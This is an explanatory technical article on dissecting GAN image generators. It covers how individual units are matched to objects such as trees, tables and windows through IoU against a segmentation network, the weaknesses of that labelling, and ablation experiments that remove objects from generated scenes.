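# Dissecting image generators: removing, adding and rewriting objects inside generative adversarial networks

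## How a GAN makes an image, and what a unit is

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that learn from a collection of images to produce new images of the same kind. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator estimates whether an image came from the collection or from the generator. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design, and within a few years GANs were producing images of faces, kitchens and churches that often passed for photographs.

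A GAN trained on photographs of churches generates images with trees beside the church, although nobody labeled the trees in its training photographs. The generator turns random numbers into pixels, and some part of that computation determines where the trees go. GAN dissection is an attempt to find that part. In later experiments, researchers switched such parts off, forced them on or rewrote them.

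Diffusion models, which are newer than GANs and form a picture by removing noise over many steps, now lead image generation. Researchers still work on GANs in narrower settings. For example, *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (De Mitri, Wang and Huber, 2025) compares GAN designs for cases where training images are scarce, as they are for rare manufacturing faults. Results about GAN units describe particular networks, most of them from 2017 to 2020, and separate experiments are needed to find out whether anything similar holds in a diffusion model.

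### Training without object labels

Write $z$ for the latent vector, the list of random numbers from which the generator $G$ makes one image, and $D(x)$ for the discriminator's estimate of the probability that image $x$ is a real photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues set the two networks against each other over a single quantity:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

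The first term is high when the discriminator gives real photographs a high probability of being real, and the second is high when it gives generated pictures a low one. Training adjusts the discriminator's weights to raise the sum and the generator's weights to lower it, in alternating steps. One step draws a batch of latent vectors and a batch of photographs and updates the discriminator, and the next draws new latent vectors and updates the generator. Early in training, the generated pictures are so poor that the discriminator gives them a probability near zero. The second term is nearly flat there, so the generator gets almost no gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training the generator to raise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has the same end point but a much stronger gradient at the start.

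They also proved that the game has only one optimum, where the density of the generated images, $p_g$, matches that of the real images, $p_{data}$. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator outputs $p_{data}(x) / (p_{data}(x) + p_g(x))$, which is ½ for every image when the densities match. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its best at every step. Real training meets neither condition and often fails, for instance by mode collapse, where the generator produces much the same image whatever the latent vector.

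The generator's weights change only in response to gradients that pass back through the discriminator. These gradients carry information about which pixel changes would make the picture look more like a photograph, but they include no outlines, captions or list of objects. Training still favours trees in about the right numbers and places, because if a generator left them out, its pictures would differ as a group from the training set and the discriminator could detect the difference. It does not specify how the generator should produce the trees internally.

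Most of the dissection experiments use the Progressive GAN, which Karras, Aila and colleagues built at the chip company NVIDIA and described in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017). Training starts with pictures of 4×4 pixels and adds layers to both networks each time the resolution doubles. Each new block of layers fades in while the discriminator processes 800,000 real images, and the enlarged network settles over another 800,000. Older layers stay trainable throughout. The loss is a later variant of the 2014 one and uses an unbounded score from the discriminator instead of a probability. The discriminator also receives a measure of how much the pictures in a batch vary, which makes missing variety easier to penalise. After training, the engineers discard the discriminator and keep the generator, whose weights stay fixed.

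### One image, layer by layer

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) dissected a version of this generator in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. It passes 512 random numbers through 15 convolutional layers and outputs a 256×256-pixel colour image.

| Layers | Grid | Units per layer | Pixels of the final picture per grid square |
|---|---|---|---|
| layer1, layer2 | 4×4 | 512 | 64×64 |
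| layer3, layer4 | 8×8 | 512 | 32×32 |
| layer5, layer6 | 16×16 | 512 | 16×16 |
| layer7, layer8 | 32×32 | 256 | 8×8 |
| layer9, layer10 | 64×64 | 128 | 4×4 |
| layer11, layer12 | 128×128 | 64 | 2×2 |
| layer13, layer14 | 256×256 | 32 | 1×1 |
| layer15 | 256×256 | 3 (red, green, blue) | 1×1 |

The first layer spreads the 512 random numbers into a 4×4 grid with 512 values in each square. The second to fourteenth layers all work in the same way. To compute each new value, a layer takes the 3×3 block of squares around a position in the previous layer, multiplies all the values there by learned weights and adds them up. It then shrinks negative results to a fifth of their size and leaves positive ones unchanged. Finally, it rescales the values in each square to a common overall magnitude, so the next layer receives only their relative strengths. Between one row of the table and the next, the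 network doubles the grid's width and height by copying each value into a 2×2 block.

A *unit* is one channel of one layer. Layer4 has 512 units, and for any one image each unit has an 8×8 grid of 64 activation values. This grid is the unit's *featuremap*, a word also used for the whole stack of 512 grids. A *location* is one square of the grid and holds 512 values, one from each unit. A unit in layer4 uses the same weights at all 64 locations (9 for each of the 512 units in the previous layer, or 4,608 in all), so a unit related to trees can play that role anywhere in the picture. Each location corresponds to a patch of 32×32 pixels in the final image, though later convolutions spread its influence somewhat beyond that patch.

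The project page for *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues) gives examples from layer4 of a generator of church scenes: unit 365 is associated with trees, unit 43 with domes, unit 14 with grass and unit 276 with towers. The feature map of unit 365 would have its high values in the left-hand columns if the picture had a tree on the left.

Such a unit is part of the computation that draws a tree, so "tree detector" is the wrong name for it. The name would fit in a network that classifies photographs, where the unit responds to a photograph that already exists. In a generator, the unit's values are computed before the image. Bau and colleagues give the example of a unit in a kitchen generator that is active on lampshades, which cannot be detecting a lampshade because none has been drawn yet.

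### Information that is present and information that is separable

Cut the generator at any layer, say layer4, and call the full featuremap there $r$. The layers up to the cut compute $r = h(z)$ and the layers after it compute $x = f(r)$, so that

$$x = f(r) = f(h(z)) = G(z)$$

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, point out that $r$ must contain the information about whether the picture has a tree and where, because the later layers have nothing else to work from. For the same reason, they studied the generator rather than the discriminator, which only needs to capture differences between real and generated images. But we learn little from the presence of this information alone, because the 512 random numbers in $z$ and the finished pixels also determine every tree in the picture.

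Their question is about form. Take a set of units $U$ and a set of locations $P$, and divide the featuremap at those locations into the part that belongs to $U$ and the part that belongs to all the other units:

$$r_{\mathbb{U},P} = (r_{U,P},\; r_{\overline{U},P})$$

Here $\mathbb{U}$ is the set of all units in the layer, and $\overline{U}$ is the set of units outside the chosen set $U$. The generator represents trees explicitly, in the paper's sense, if there is a set $U$ such that the drawing of trees at $P$ depends mainly on the units in $U$ and hardly at all on those in $\overline{U}$. When $U$ is small, say 20 units out of 512, setting those units to zero should remove the trees and leave the church. If the tree information is instead spread across all 512 units and mixed with information about walls and sky, a separate program might still learn to detect the trees from $r$, but no small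 group of units would turn them on or off. A unit can also be active wherever trees appear and contribute nothing to drawing them, so even when a unit's activity closely matches an object, an intervention is needed to show that the unit helps draw it.

The broader question on the project page is whether a computer draws a scene by composing it from objects or by memorising an image and replaying it. Finding separable tree units would be evidence for composition. Not finding them would be weaker evidence against it, because a network could compose scenes from objects and still encode each object across many units.

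### The photographs, the segmentation network and the realism score

The training photographs come from LSUN, a dataset with around a million images in each of 10 scene categories and more in each of 20 object categories. To build it, Yu, Seff and colleagues (2015, *LSUN*) gathered candidates through image search and paid workers to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture showed a kitchen. Classifiers then labelled the rest, about 40 images for every one that a person labelled. Each label applies to the whole picture and doesn't give the position of anything in it. The generator never receives the label. Karras and colleagues trained a separate Progressive GAN for each category, using 100,000 photographs for each except bedrooms and dogs, where they used all the photographs available.

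Object names are used only for measurement. They come from a segmentation network, a separate model that labels each pixel of an image with an object class. The experimenters used the network from *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2018), which was trained on a different set of scene photographs with labelled regions. In the 2018 experiments, it could label 336 classes of object, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. For example, it can mark the tree pixels in a generated image of a church, so that they can be counted before and after an intervention.

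The segmentation network is imprecise. Bau and colleagues report an average accuracy of 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials, measured as the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. These averages span many classes, so they don't show how well the network does on trees alone. It also does worse on pictures unlike the ones it learned from. When Bau and colleagues dissected an older bedroom generator with distorted output, the network labelled parts of the bedrooms as sky, ground and buildings, and they had to set aside the units behind the least realistic pictures before the labels made sense. A drop in the count of tree pixels can therefore mean that the trees have gone, or that the picture has become too odd for the network to recognise them.

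This is one reason to measure realism separately. The usual score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. It passes a large set of real images and a large set of generated ones (50,000 in their experiments) through Inception-v3, a network that had learned to classify photographs, and takes the activations from a late layer. It then compares the mean $m$ and covariance $C$ of the generated set with those of the real set, $m_w$ and $C_w$:

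$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m - m_w\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2(C C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

A lower score is better, and zero means that the two sets have the same mean and covariance. Heusel and colleagues damaged face photographs with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls, and the score rose steadily with the damage. However, classifiers of this kind rely more on texture than on shape, and *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019) shows pairs of generators with identical FID but plainly different quality. The score also compares sets of images, so it cannot be used to grade a single edited picture.

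### What StyleGAN and StyleGAN2 changed

In the Progressive GAN the latent vector enters once, at the bottom. The StyleGAN of Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, feeds it in at every layer. The bottom of the network is now a learned 4×4×512 block that is the same for all images. A small network of eight layers first converts $z$ into a second vector $w$, also of 512 numbers, and each layer derives from $w$ its own *style*: a scale $y_{s,i}$ and an offset $y_{b,i}$ for each unit $i$. The layer brings the unit's featuremap $x_i$ to zero mean and unit variance and then applies the style:

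$$y_{s,i}\,\frac{x_i - \mu(x_i)}{\sigma(x_i)} + y_{b,i}$$

Both numbers apply equally at every location. New random noise added at each layer supplies details such as the placement of individual hairs. When Karras and colleagues copied styles from one face to another, the styles at the 4×4 and 8×8 layers transferred pose, face shape and eyeglasses, while those at 64×64 and above transferred mainly the colour scheme.

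With this design, $x$ is no longer a function of $r$ alone, because the layers above the cut also receive styles and noise. The featuremap at one layer therefore need not hold everything that determines the objects, and an experimenter has more places to intervene.

StyleGAN2, described in a 2019 paper, removed the blobs like water droplets that appeared in most StyleGAN pictures. Even when a droplet wasn't visible in the picture, it showed up in the featuremaps from 64×64 upwards. Karras and colleagues traced the droplets to the normalising step, which removes information about how strong the featuremaps are relative to one another. They hypothesised that a strong local spike dominated a featuremap's statistics and so let the generator set the signal strength elsewhere. The droplets vanished when they removed the step. They also dropped progressive growing, which had left details such as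 teeth stuck in place while the rest of the face moved. On a standard set of face photographs, FID fell from 8.04 for the Progressive GAN to 4.40 for StyleGAN and 2.84 for StyleGAN2.

In place of the old normalisation, StyleGAN2 multiplies the convolution's weights by the style and then rescales them to keep the expected size of the output constant:

$$w'_{ijk} = s_i \, w_{ijk}$$

Here $i$ indexes the incoming units, $j$ the outgoing units and $k$ the positions in the 3×3 window. Each incoming unit now has a single number, $s_i$, that strengthens or weakens it across the whole picture. Changing $s_i$ therefore differs from forcing a unit to zero over one tree, which changes the unit only in that part of the picture.

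## Finding units that match trees, tables and ovens

A generator's units have no labels after training, so in dissection the experimenters label them by comparing each unit's feature map with the segmentation network's output for the same picture. If a unit's most active region consistently overlaps the tree pixels across many pictures, they label the unit "tree".

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) developed this comparison for networks that classify photographs, using photographs in which people had already outlined the objects. Generated pictures have no such outlines, so Bau and colleagues replaced the human annotators with a segmentation network when they studied generators in 2018.

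### From a featuremap to a label

To score one unit against one class, such as trees, the experimenters:

1. generate a sample of pictures (1,000 for the examples in the 2018 paper) and record the unit's featuremap for each;
2. enlarge the featuremap to the size of the picture, so that an 8×8 grid becomes a smooth 256×256 map;
3. mark every pixel where the enlarged map exceeds a threshold;
4. run the segmentation network and mark every pixel that it labels as tree;
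5. count the pixels with both marks and the pixels with at least one, add up each count over all the pictures, and divide the first total by the second.

The result is the intersection over union, or IoU. They repeat this for every class that the segmentation network can label and give the unit the name of the class with the highest score. Write $r^{\uparrow}_{u}$ for the enlarged featuremap of unit $u$, $t$ for the threshold and $s_c(x)$ for the pixels of picture $x$ that belong to class $c$. Then

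$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,\left|(r^{\uparrow}_{u} > t) \wedge s_c(x)\right|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,\left|(r^{\uparrow}_{u} > t) \vee s_c(x)\right|}$$

The vertical bars count pixels, $\wedge$ means "both", $\vee$ means "at least one", and $\mathbb{E}_z$ is the average over random latent vectors.

Suppose a unit is active on 25 pixels of a small picture, a tree covers 30, and the two regions share 15. Together they cover 25 + 30 − 15 = 40 pixels, so the IoU is 15/40, or 0.375. Pictures without trees also count, so if the unit is active on 5 pixels of a second picture that has no tree, the IoU across both pictures falls to 15/45, or 0.33. A unit therefore scores well only if it is active on most of the tree area and on little else.

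### Two ways to set the threshold

Activations are continuous numbers, so the score depends on where "active" begins. In 2018, Bau and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each pair of unit and class:

$$t_{u,c} = \arg\max_t \frac{I(r^{\uparrow}_{u} > t;\; s_c(x))}{H(r^{\uparrow}_{u} > t,\; s_c(x))}$$

Each pixel has two yes-or-no labels, one for whether the unit is above the threshold there and one for whether the pixel belongs to a tree. The joint entropy $H$ measures the uncertainty in the pair, and the mutual information $I$ measures how much one label reveals about the other. The information quality ratio, $I/H$, is 1 when the region above the threshold is identical to the tree region and 0 when the two are unrelated.

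If the small picture above has 100 pixels, the joint entropy is about 1.60 bits and the mutual information about 0.10 bits, which gives a ratio of 0.06. If a higher threshold leaves only 15 pixels active, 13 of them on the tree, the ratio rises to 0.14, so the experimenters would choose the higher threshold. They choose the threshold on a separate set of pictures, because tuning it on the test pictures would inflate the score.

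The 2020 paper by Bau and colleagues uses a simpler rule. Each unit gets one threshold for all classes, the level that its activations exceed at 1% of all positions across all pictures. This fixes the marked area at 1% of the total, which limits the score for large objects. A class that fills more than a quarter of all pixels cannot reach an IoU of 0.04, even if every marked pixel lies inside it. Scores from the two papers are therefore not comparable.

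| | Threshold for "active" | Cut-off for a label | Object outlines from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, classifiers | top 0.5% of the unit's activations | IoU above 0.04 | people |
| 2018, generators | most informative level for each unit and class | IoU above 0.05 and pixel accuracy above 0.75 | segmentation network |
| 2020, both | top 1% of the unit's activations | IoU above 0.04 | segmentation network |

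### How low the cut-offs are

A cut-off of 0.04 or 0.05 is very low. If a unit is active on 25 pixels of a 100-pixel picture and a tree covers 30, an overlap of only three pixels gives an IoU of 3/52, or 0.058, which passes either cut-off. The 2018 paper also requires the unit and the segmentation to agree on more than 75% of pixels, which would rule out this match. But that condition is easy to meet when both regions are small, because most of the picture then lies outside both. Two unrelated regions that each cover a tenth of the picture have an expected IoU of about 0.05 and agree on 82% of pixels. Each unit is also compared with several hundred classes, so it has many chances to match one by coincidence. Chance matches are less of a worry under the 2020 rule, since an unrelated unit would score below 0.01.

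Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, objects that the 2017 paper set its cut-off surprisingly low and gave no reason for the number. Even the best units shown there reach an IoU of only about 0.3, and up to 37 units of one classifier match the single concept "airplane". Bau and colleagues had already partly answered this objection by reporting that a different cut-off changes how many units count as matches in every network but leaves the ranking of the networks the same. This supports comparisons between networks but doesn't establish how many units in any one network should be labelled with a concept.

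Another experiment in the 2017 paper is better evidence that the matches are more than coincidence. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier with 256 random mixtures of those units. A compensating change in the next layer keeps the classifier's answers exactly the same, so the mixtures carry the same information. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. If the cut-off were so low that almost anything passed, the mixtures should have matched about as many concepts as the original units. However, the experiment used a classifier, and a generator may behave differently.

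A unit with a low IoU can still detect an object's presence fairly well, even if it outlines the object badly. In another scene classifier, Bau and colleagues found a unit whose active region matched airplanes with an IoU of only 0.09. They then tested the unit on a separate collection of photographs, applying a single cut-off to its highest activation in each. This distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

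Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested whether IoU is a sound measure. They compared 18 ways of scoring a label for a unit, using image classifiers and language models. One test deleted half of a concept's labels at random, and another added random labels until there were twice as many. A sound score should drop in both cases. IoU dropped for 93.6% of units in the first test and 99.8% in the second, and only four other measures passed both. IoU did less well on units whose function was already known, such as those in a classifier's final layer. For these units, correlation separated right labels from wrong ones better, scoring 0.88 against IoU's 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Oikarinen and colleagues attributed the gap to IoU's threshold, which turns a range of activation values into a yes or no.

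### Tables, sofas and stoves

Bau and colleagues found that unit 65 in layer3 of a dining-room generator matches tables with an IoU of 0.34. The layer has an 8×8 grid, so the enlarged map is too blurry to follow a table's edge, and a score near 1 was not possible. The tables differ in colour, material, shape, viewpoint and clutter, which is evidence against the idea that the unit stands for one fixed pattern of pixels. Unit 37 in layer4 of a living-room generator matches sofas with an IoU of 0.29.

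In the dining-room layer, 31 of the 512 units match tables or parts of tables, and in the living-room layer, 65 units match sofas. Having several units per object makes a generator harder to take apart. Some of the sofa units may contribute most to drawing sofas while others are merely active in the same places, and the IoU does not distinguish between them.

The object classes that units match depend on the training photographs. The kitchen generator has units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools. The conference-room generator has separate units for people's heads and bodies, and the project page of Bau and colleagues also shows one for business suits.

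For the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues dissected every layer of a generator of kitchen images. In layer5 they counted 19 units that match objects, 41 that match parts of objects, one that matches a material and six that match colours. The ovens or chairs that match a single unit again vary widely in style.

The kitchen generator's units matched more parts than whole objects, perhaps partly because the list of possible labels contains 1,452 parts and only 335 objects. The experimenters made most of these parts by splitting each object class into a top, bottom, left and right half, so a unit that is active on the upper half of ovens counts as a part unit. But the long list of parts cannot by itself explain the result, because the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, tested with the same list and thresholds, matched 51 object classes and only 22 parts. Some of the difference between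 the two networks may come from the pictures, since kitchens contain fewer kinds of object than the classifier's 365 kinds of scene.

### Matches by layer and by training

Bau and colleagues also went through all 14 internal layers of the living-room generator. In the first layer, the only matches were two units with a bias towards the ceiling. Matches with objects and their parts are common from layer4 to layer7, and layer4 to layer6 match the widest variety of objects. From layer10 onwards, the units match materials, edges and colours instead.

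Bau and colleagues describe the first layer as entangled, meaning that its units do not correspond to separate objects. The layer's coarse grid probably also makes objects harder to match. Each square of layer1 covers 64×64 pixels of the final picture, which is too coarse for a lamp or a chair but good enough for a ceiling, which is large and nearly always at the top. The grid is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the table unit in the dining-room generator reaches 0.34 on a grid only twice as fine. In layer10, each square covers 4×4 pixels, about the size of a bit of edge or texture.

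In the scene classifier, by contrast, the number of matched object classes is highest in the last convolutional layer. That layer is far from the pixels because a classifier takes an image as input, whereas a generator outputs one. Object units are most common far from the pixels in both networks, but the generator has none right next to the random numbers it starts from.

Changes in training also affected the number of matches. Karras and colleagues had trained several versions of the Progressive GAN, and Bau and colleagues dissected layer4 of three of them. The plain version lacked both the measure of batch variety and the rescaling of values at each location. Adding the batch measure raised the number of object, part and material types with a matching unit by more than 40%. Adding the rescaling as well raised the number of matching units by 19%. The pictures became more realistic at each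 step. The first increase would fit the purpose of the batch measure, but three networks are too few to establish that better generators have more object units.

In a bedroom generator, the number of units that match an object, the number of object classes with a matching unit and the average IoU also increased during training, from one saved copy of the network to the next. Bau and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator gradually learns the structure of a bedroom. But a Progressive GAN starts with tiny pictures, in which beds are hard for a segmentation network to detect whatever the units encode. Some of the early growth may therefore come from the larger pictures rather than from changes in the units.

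### Comparing the labels with people's

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues paid online workers to name all 512 units in layer4 of the living-room generator. Each worker saw the pictures in which a unit was most active, with the active patches highlighted, and described the patches in one or two words. Each unit received five to nine descriptions, for a total of 3,728.

| Outcome | Units |
|---|---|
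| Units in the layer | 512 |
| At least half of the descriptions used the same word | 201 |
| Of these 201, units that dissection also labelled (IoU above 0.05) | 154 |
| Of these 154, units with the same word from both | 104 |
| Of these 154, units whose dissection label most raters judged accurate | 149 |

Where the human and dissection labels differed, their meanings were mostly close, such as "ottoman" for "sofa", "curtain" for "window" and "painting" for "picture". A second group of workers then judged the labels and accepted 149 of the 154 from dissection and all 201 from people. The dissection labels did better than in 2017, when raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in a classifier's last convolutional layer and only 37% in its first, where the list of concepts had few good words for simple patterns.

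For the remaining 311 units, about three fifths of the layer, fewer than half of the workers gave the same description, so there was no agreed answer to check a label against. The favourable figures apply only to the units that people found easy to name.

The five labels were rejected because the workers had seen only the 20 pictures with the highest activation, while dissection used 1,000. One unit was active mainly on sofas in its top pictures, so people called it a sofa unit. Over the full sample it was active mostly on ceilings, so dissection labelled it "ceiling". The raters counted "ceiling" as a mistake, but it arguably describes the unit better because it is based on 1,000 pictures.

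Oikarinen and colleagues explain why such a check is weak. Raters who see only a unit's strongest activations can judge whether the object is present there, but not how often it appears while the unit is inactive. This makes it easy for an overly general label to pass. If a unit is active only on dogs and cats, for example, "animal" fits every picture the raters see, but IoU would penalise that label because the unit is inactive on all other animals. The 149 approvals therefore show that the labels fit the highlighted patches, but not how much of each class the units cover.

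People agreed on a description for another 47 units, but dissection gave them no confident label. Some of these units matched things that were not on the segmentation network's list of household objects and materials. Unit 11, for instance, is consistently active on letterbox bars, the white strips above and below some of the pictures, which the generator evidently learned from its training photographs.

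La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) address this limit in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* by using segmentation models that accept any written list of concepts. If a unit seems to respond to something missing from the list, the user adds a word and reruns the comparison. One unit of a scene classifier had the label "trade name", and its score improved once they added "shop" and "shop window" as options. Even the newer segmentation models handle abstract patterns poorly, so letterbox bars might still go unnamed.

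### Errors in the segmentation network

Every IoU in these experiments compares a unit with the segmentation network's labels for an object, such as a sofa, and those labels contain errors. The network's average score on objects is 23.4%, but Xiao and colleagues average over 335 object classes with equal weight, and a class could qualify with as few as 50 images in the whole dataset. The network labels 77.1% of object pixels correctly. Its labels are therefore probably more reliable for common objects than the 23.4% average suggests, and less reliable for rare ones.

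Random errors in the outlines lower a unit's score, so they tend to hide matches. Consistent errors are a bigger problem because they can create false matches. In the older bedroom generator, for example, units that were active on a particular distortion often matched "sky" or "building". Bau and colleagues therefore measured each unit's realism by computing the FID of the pictures in which it was most active, and ignored units that scored 55 or higher. This removed most of the false labels. The cutoff of 55 suits that generator and would have to be set again for another.

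La Rosa and Gilpin's comparison shows how much the labels depend on the source of the outlines. They labelled 512 units of a scene classifier twice, once with human outlines and once with outlines from a segmentation model. Each label could combine up to three concepts. For the units' highest activations, the two sets of labels shared only 56% of their concepts, though many of the disagreements were slight, such as "CD player" against "video player". The average IoU at these activations was 0.07 with human outlines and 0.08 with the model's, so low scores are normal even with human outlines and labels that can combine three concepts.

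### A window unit that is sometimes silent

Unit 314 of the kitchen generator matches parts of windows. To test how well this unit predicts whether a picture will contain a large window, Bau and colleagues recorded its highest activation in each of 800 generated pictures in which windows filled more than 5% of the area and 800 in which they did not. A cut-off at 8.03 sorted the pictures with 78.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

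Unit 314 carries information about windows, but large windows often appeared in pictures where it was inactive. Bau and colleagues conclude that other units could also produce windows. All the units together might therefore predict windows better than unit 314 alone.

Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept: the part must be active when the concept is present, and removing or changing it must affect what the network does with that concept. Unit 314 meets the first condition only in part. Its IoU and 78.2% accuracy don't show whether it meets the second, which has to be tested by switching units off and counting the window pixels that remain.

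## Removing trees, people and windows by switching units off

Suppose units A and B in layer4 are both active wherever a tree will appear, but the next layer multiplies A's values by large weights and B's by weights close to zero. Dissection would label both units "tree", although only A affects the picture. A unit may also help to draw trees even if the area where it is active matches them poorly. And an object usually depends on several units, so changing just one contributing unit may have no visible effect.

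To find out which units matter, Bau and colleagues changed the units' values partway through the computation and measured the effect on the picture. A Progressive GAN suits this experiment because the same latent vector always gives the same picture, so any difference between the pictures generated with and without the change is caused by it.

### Forcing units off and on

*Ablation* means forcing a set of units $U$ to zero at a set of locations $P$ and letting the later layers run as usual. The weights stay the same and nobody retrains anything. *Insertion* forces the same units to a high value $k$ instead. Writing $r_{\overline{U,P}}$ for all the activations that the experimenter leaves alone, the two altered pictures are

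$$x_a = f(0,\; r_{\overline{U,P}}), \qquad x_i = f(k,\; r_{\overline{U,P}})$$

The value $k$ depends on the unit and the class. For trees, it is the unit's average activation at locations where the segmentation network finds trees, weighted toward locations that trees cover more fully.

The average causal effect, or ACE, of the units $U$ on class $c$ compares how much of the object appears in the two altered pictures:

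$$\delta_{U \to c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]}{\mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x)]}$$

In an invented example, trees cover 10% of pixels normally, 15% with the units forced on and 4.7% with them forced off. The effect is (0.15 − 0.047) / 0.10, or 1.03. Dividing by the normal amount makes rare objects comparable with common ones. If doors cover 1% of pixels normally, 1.5% with their units forced on and 0.47% with them forced off, the raw difference is a tenth as large as for trees, but the normalized effect is still 1.03.

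A single score for forcing units on and off can mislead. In the tree example, 0.50 of the effect comes from added trees and 0.53 from removed ones. Units that raised tree cover to 20.3% when forced on but changed nothing when forced off would also score 1.03, even though the generator could evidently draw its usual trees without them. The useful figure for object removal is the share of the object's pixels that disappears when the units are switched off, and Bau and colleagues report their removal results this way.

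Other researchers use the same term for a different quantity. *Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning*, a 2020 survey by Moraffah, Karami and colleagues, describes a version that sets a neuron to some value, averages the network's output and subtracts the average output over all the values the neuron can take. Dissection compares units switched on with units set to zero, so its results depend on whether zero is a sensible value for "off".

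### Searching for a causal set

There are about 4 × 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, far too many to try. Bau and colleagues therefore gave each unit a dial $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1 and let the two interventions be partial:

$$x'_a = f\big((1-\alpha)\odot r_{\mathbb{U},P},\; r_{\mathbb{U},\overline{P}}\big), \qquad x'_i = f\big(\alpha\odot k + (1-\alpha)\odot r_{\mathbb{U},P},\; r_{\mathbb{U},\overline{P}}\big)$$

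The symbol $\odot$ means that each unit has its own multiplier, and $\overline{P}$ stands for the locations outside $P$. A dial at 0 leaves the unit alone, and a dial at 1 forces it fully off or on. At 0.25, a unit keeps three quarters of its value in the ablated picture and moves a quarter of the way to $k$ in the other one. Because the dials move continuously, gradient descent can adjust all 512 together. The search goes as follows:

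1. Set each dial to the unit's IoU for the class, divided by the highest IoU in the layer. If the best tree unit has an IoU of 0.30, it starts at 1, and a unit with 0.06 starts at 0.2.
2. Draw random latent vectors and locations. Half of the locations contain the object. The other half do not, but the object would appear there if every unit were set to $k$. With purely random locations, a search for door units would spend most of its time on sky and grass, where no setting produces a door.
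3. Generate both altered pictures, measure the object in each with the segmentation network, and adjust the dials to reduce $-\delta_{\alpha\to c} + \lambda\|\alpha\|_2$. This raises the causal effect and keeps the dials low.
4. Clamp every dial to the range from 0 to 1 and go back to step 2.
5. At the end, keep the 20 highest dials and set the rest to zero.

The L2 penalty discourages high dial settings but doesn't force most of them to exactly zero. The experimenters therefore chose the number 20 themselves, and used it for every class and generator so that the results would be comparable. The search would reward any change that lowers the segmentation network's count, even one that makes trees unrecognisable without removing them, so someone still has to look at the pictures.

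The simpler alternative is to take the 20 units with the highest IoU. That list can include units like B in the example above, which are active on trees but have no effect, and it can miss units that match the outlines of trees poorly but help to draw them. The search can correct both errors. Bau and colleagues compared the two rankings on trees in the church generator, where zeroing larger sets of units removed more of the trees and left the buildings intact.

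In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues ranked the tree units by IoU alone. This makes the result better evidence on whether units that match trees also cause them to appear. The search selects units for their effect, so a large effect is partly a result of the selection. IoU doesn't measure what happens when a unit is set to zero, so if the trees still disappear, the match did predict a causal role.

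### Trees, and the walls behind them

The 20 units of layer4 that best match trees make up 4% of the layer. When Bau and colleagues set them to zero while generating 10,000 random church pictures, the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3%. The trees were fewer and smaller, the buildings did not change, and the pictures looked about as realistic as before.

A small set of units accounts for about half of the trees, and the rest must come from elsewhere in the layer. These units are therefore not an explicit representation of trees in the 2018 paper's sense.

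Bau and colleagues ran a fuller test on a scene classifier. Zeroing the 20 units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts cut its accuracy on that class from 81.4% to 53.5%, where guessing gives 50%. Zeroing the other 492 units instead left accuracy at 77.7%. The 20 units were therefore necessary for the task and nearly sufficient. The tree experiment tests only necessity, because a church generator with 492 units at zero would probably not produce a church.

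The altered pictures showed walls and windows where a tree had stood in front of a church. Bau and colleagues infer that the generator had computed details of the building behind the tree, and they take this as strong evidence that it models the scene and not only the visible pixels. Part of this inference is sound, because zeroing units adds no information about buildings. Whatever determines the new wall must already be in the other 492 units or at nearby locations.

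However, that information could be as little as "this is part of a church front". The later layers turn such features into stone and windows in every picture, and they may have produced just a typical wall once the tree features were gone. The original picture has no wall at that spot to compare with the new one. A stricter test would be to check whether the 492 remaining units at the tree's location predict details of the new wall, such as a window, that the units at neighbouring locations do not.

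### Conference rooms and bedrooms

In the 2018 experiments, Bau and colleagues used the search to find 20 units for each of five objects in a generator of conference-room pictures. They then zeroed each object's 20 units in turn across 1,000 random pictures. Most of the people, curtains and windows vanished. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared.

They also zeroed 20 window units in generators for five kinds of scene. Windows were easy to remove from conference rooms, but removing them from bedrooms was as hard as removing tables and chairs from conference rooms. In some scenes the windows shrank or became fewer, and in others paintings replaced them, which lowers the count of window pixels but leaves a framed rectangle on the wall. Some units outside the set probably encode the rectangle, and the window units only help determine what it becomes.

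Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is harder to remove when it is less optional in the scenes the generator has learned to produce. Chairs define a conference room, and building codes require windows in bedrooms. They did not test this hypothesis.

The discriminator is not used after training, so any resistance to removing chairs must come from the generator's weights. If nearly every training photograph of a conference room has chairs, controlling them separately would not improve the generator's output during training. The chairs may therefore come from the same features that make the picture a conference room, and zeroing 20 chair units would not change those features.

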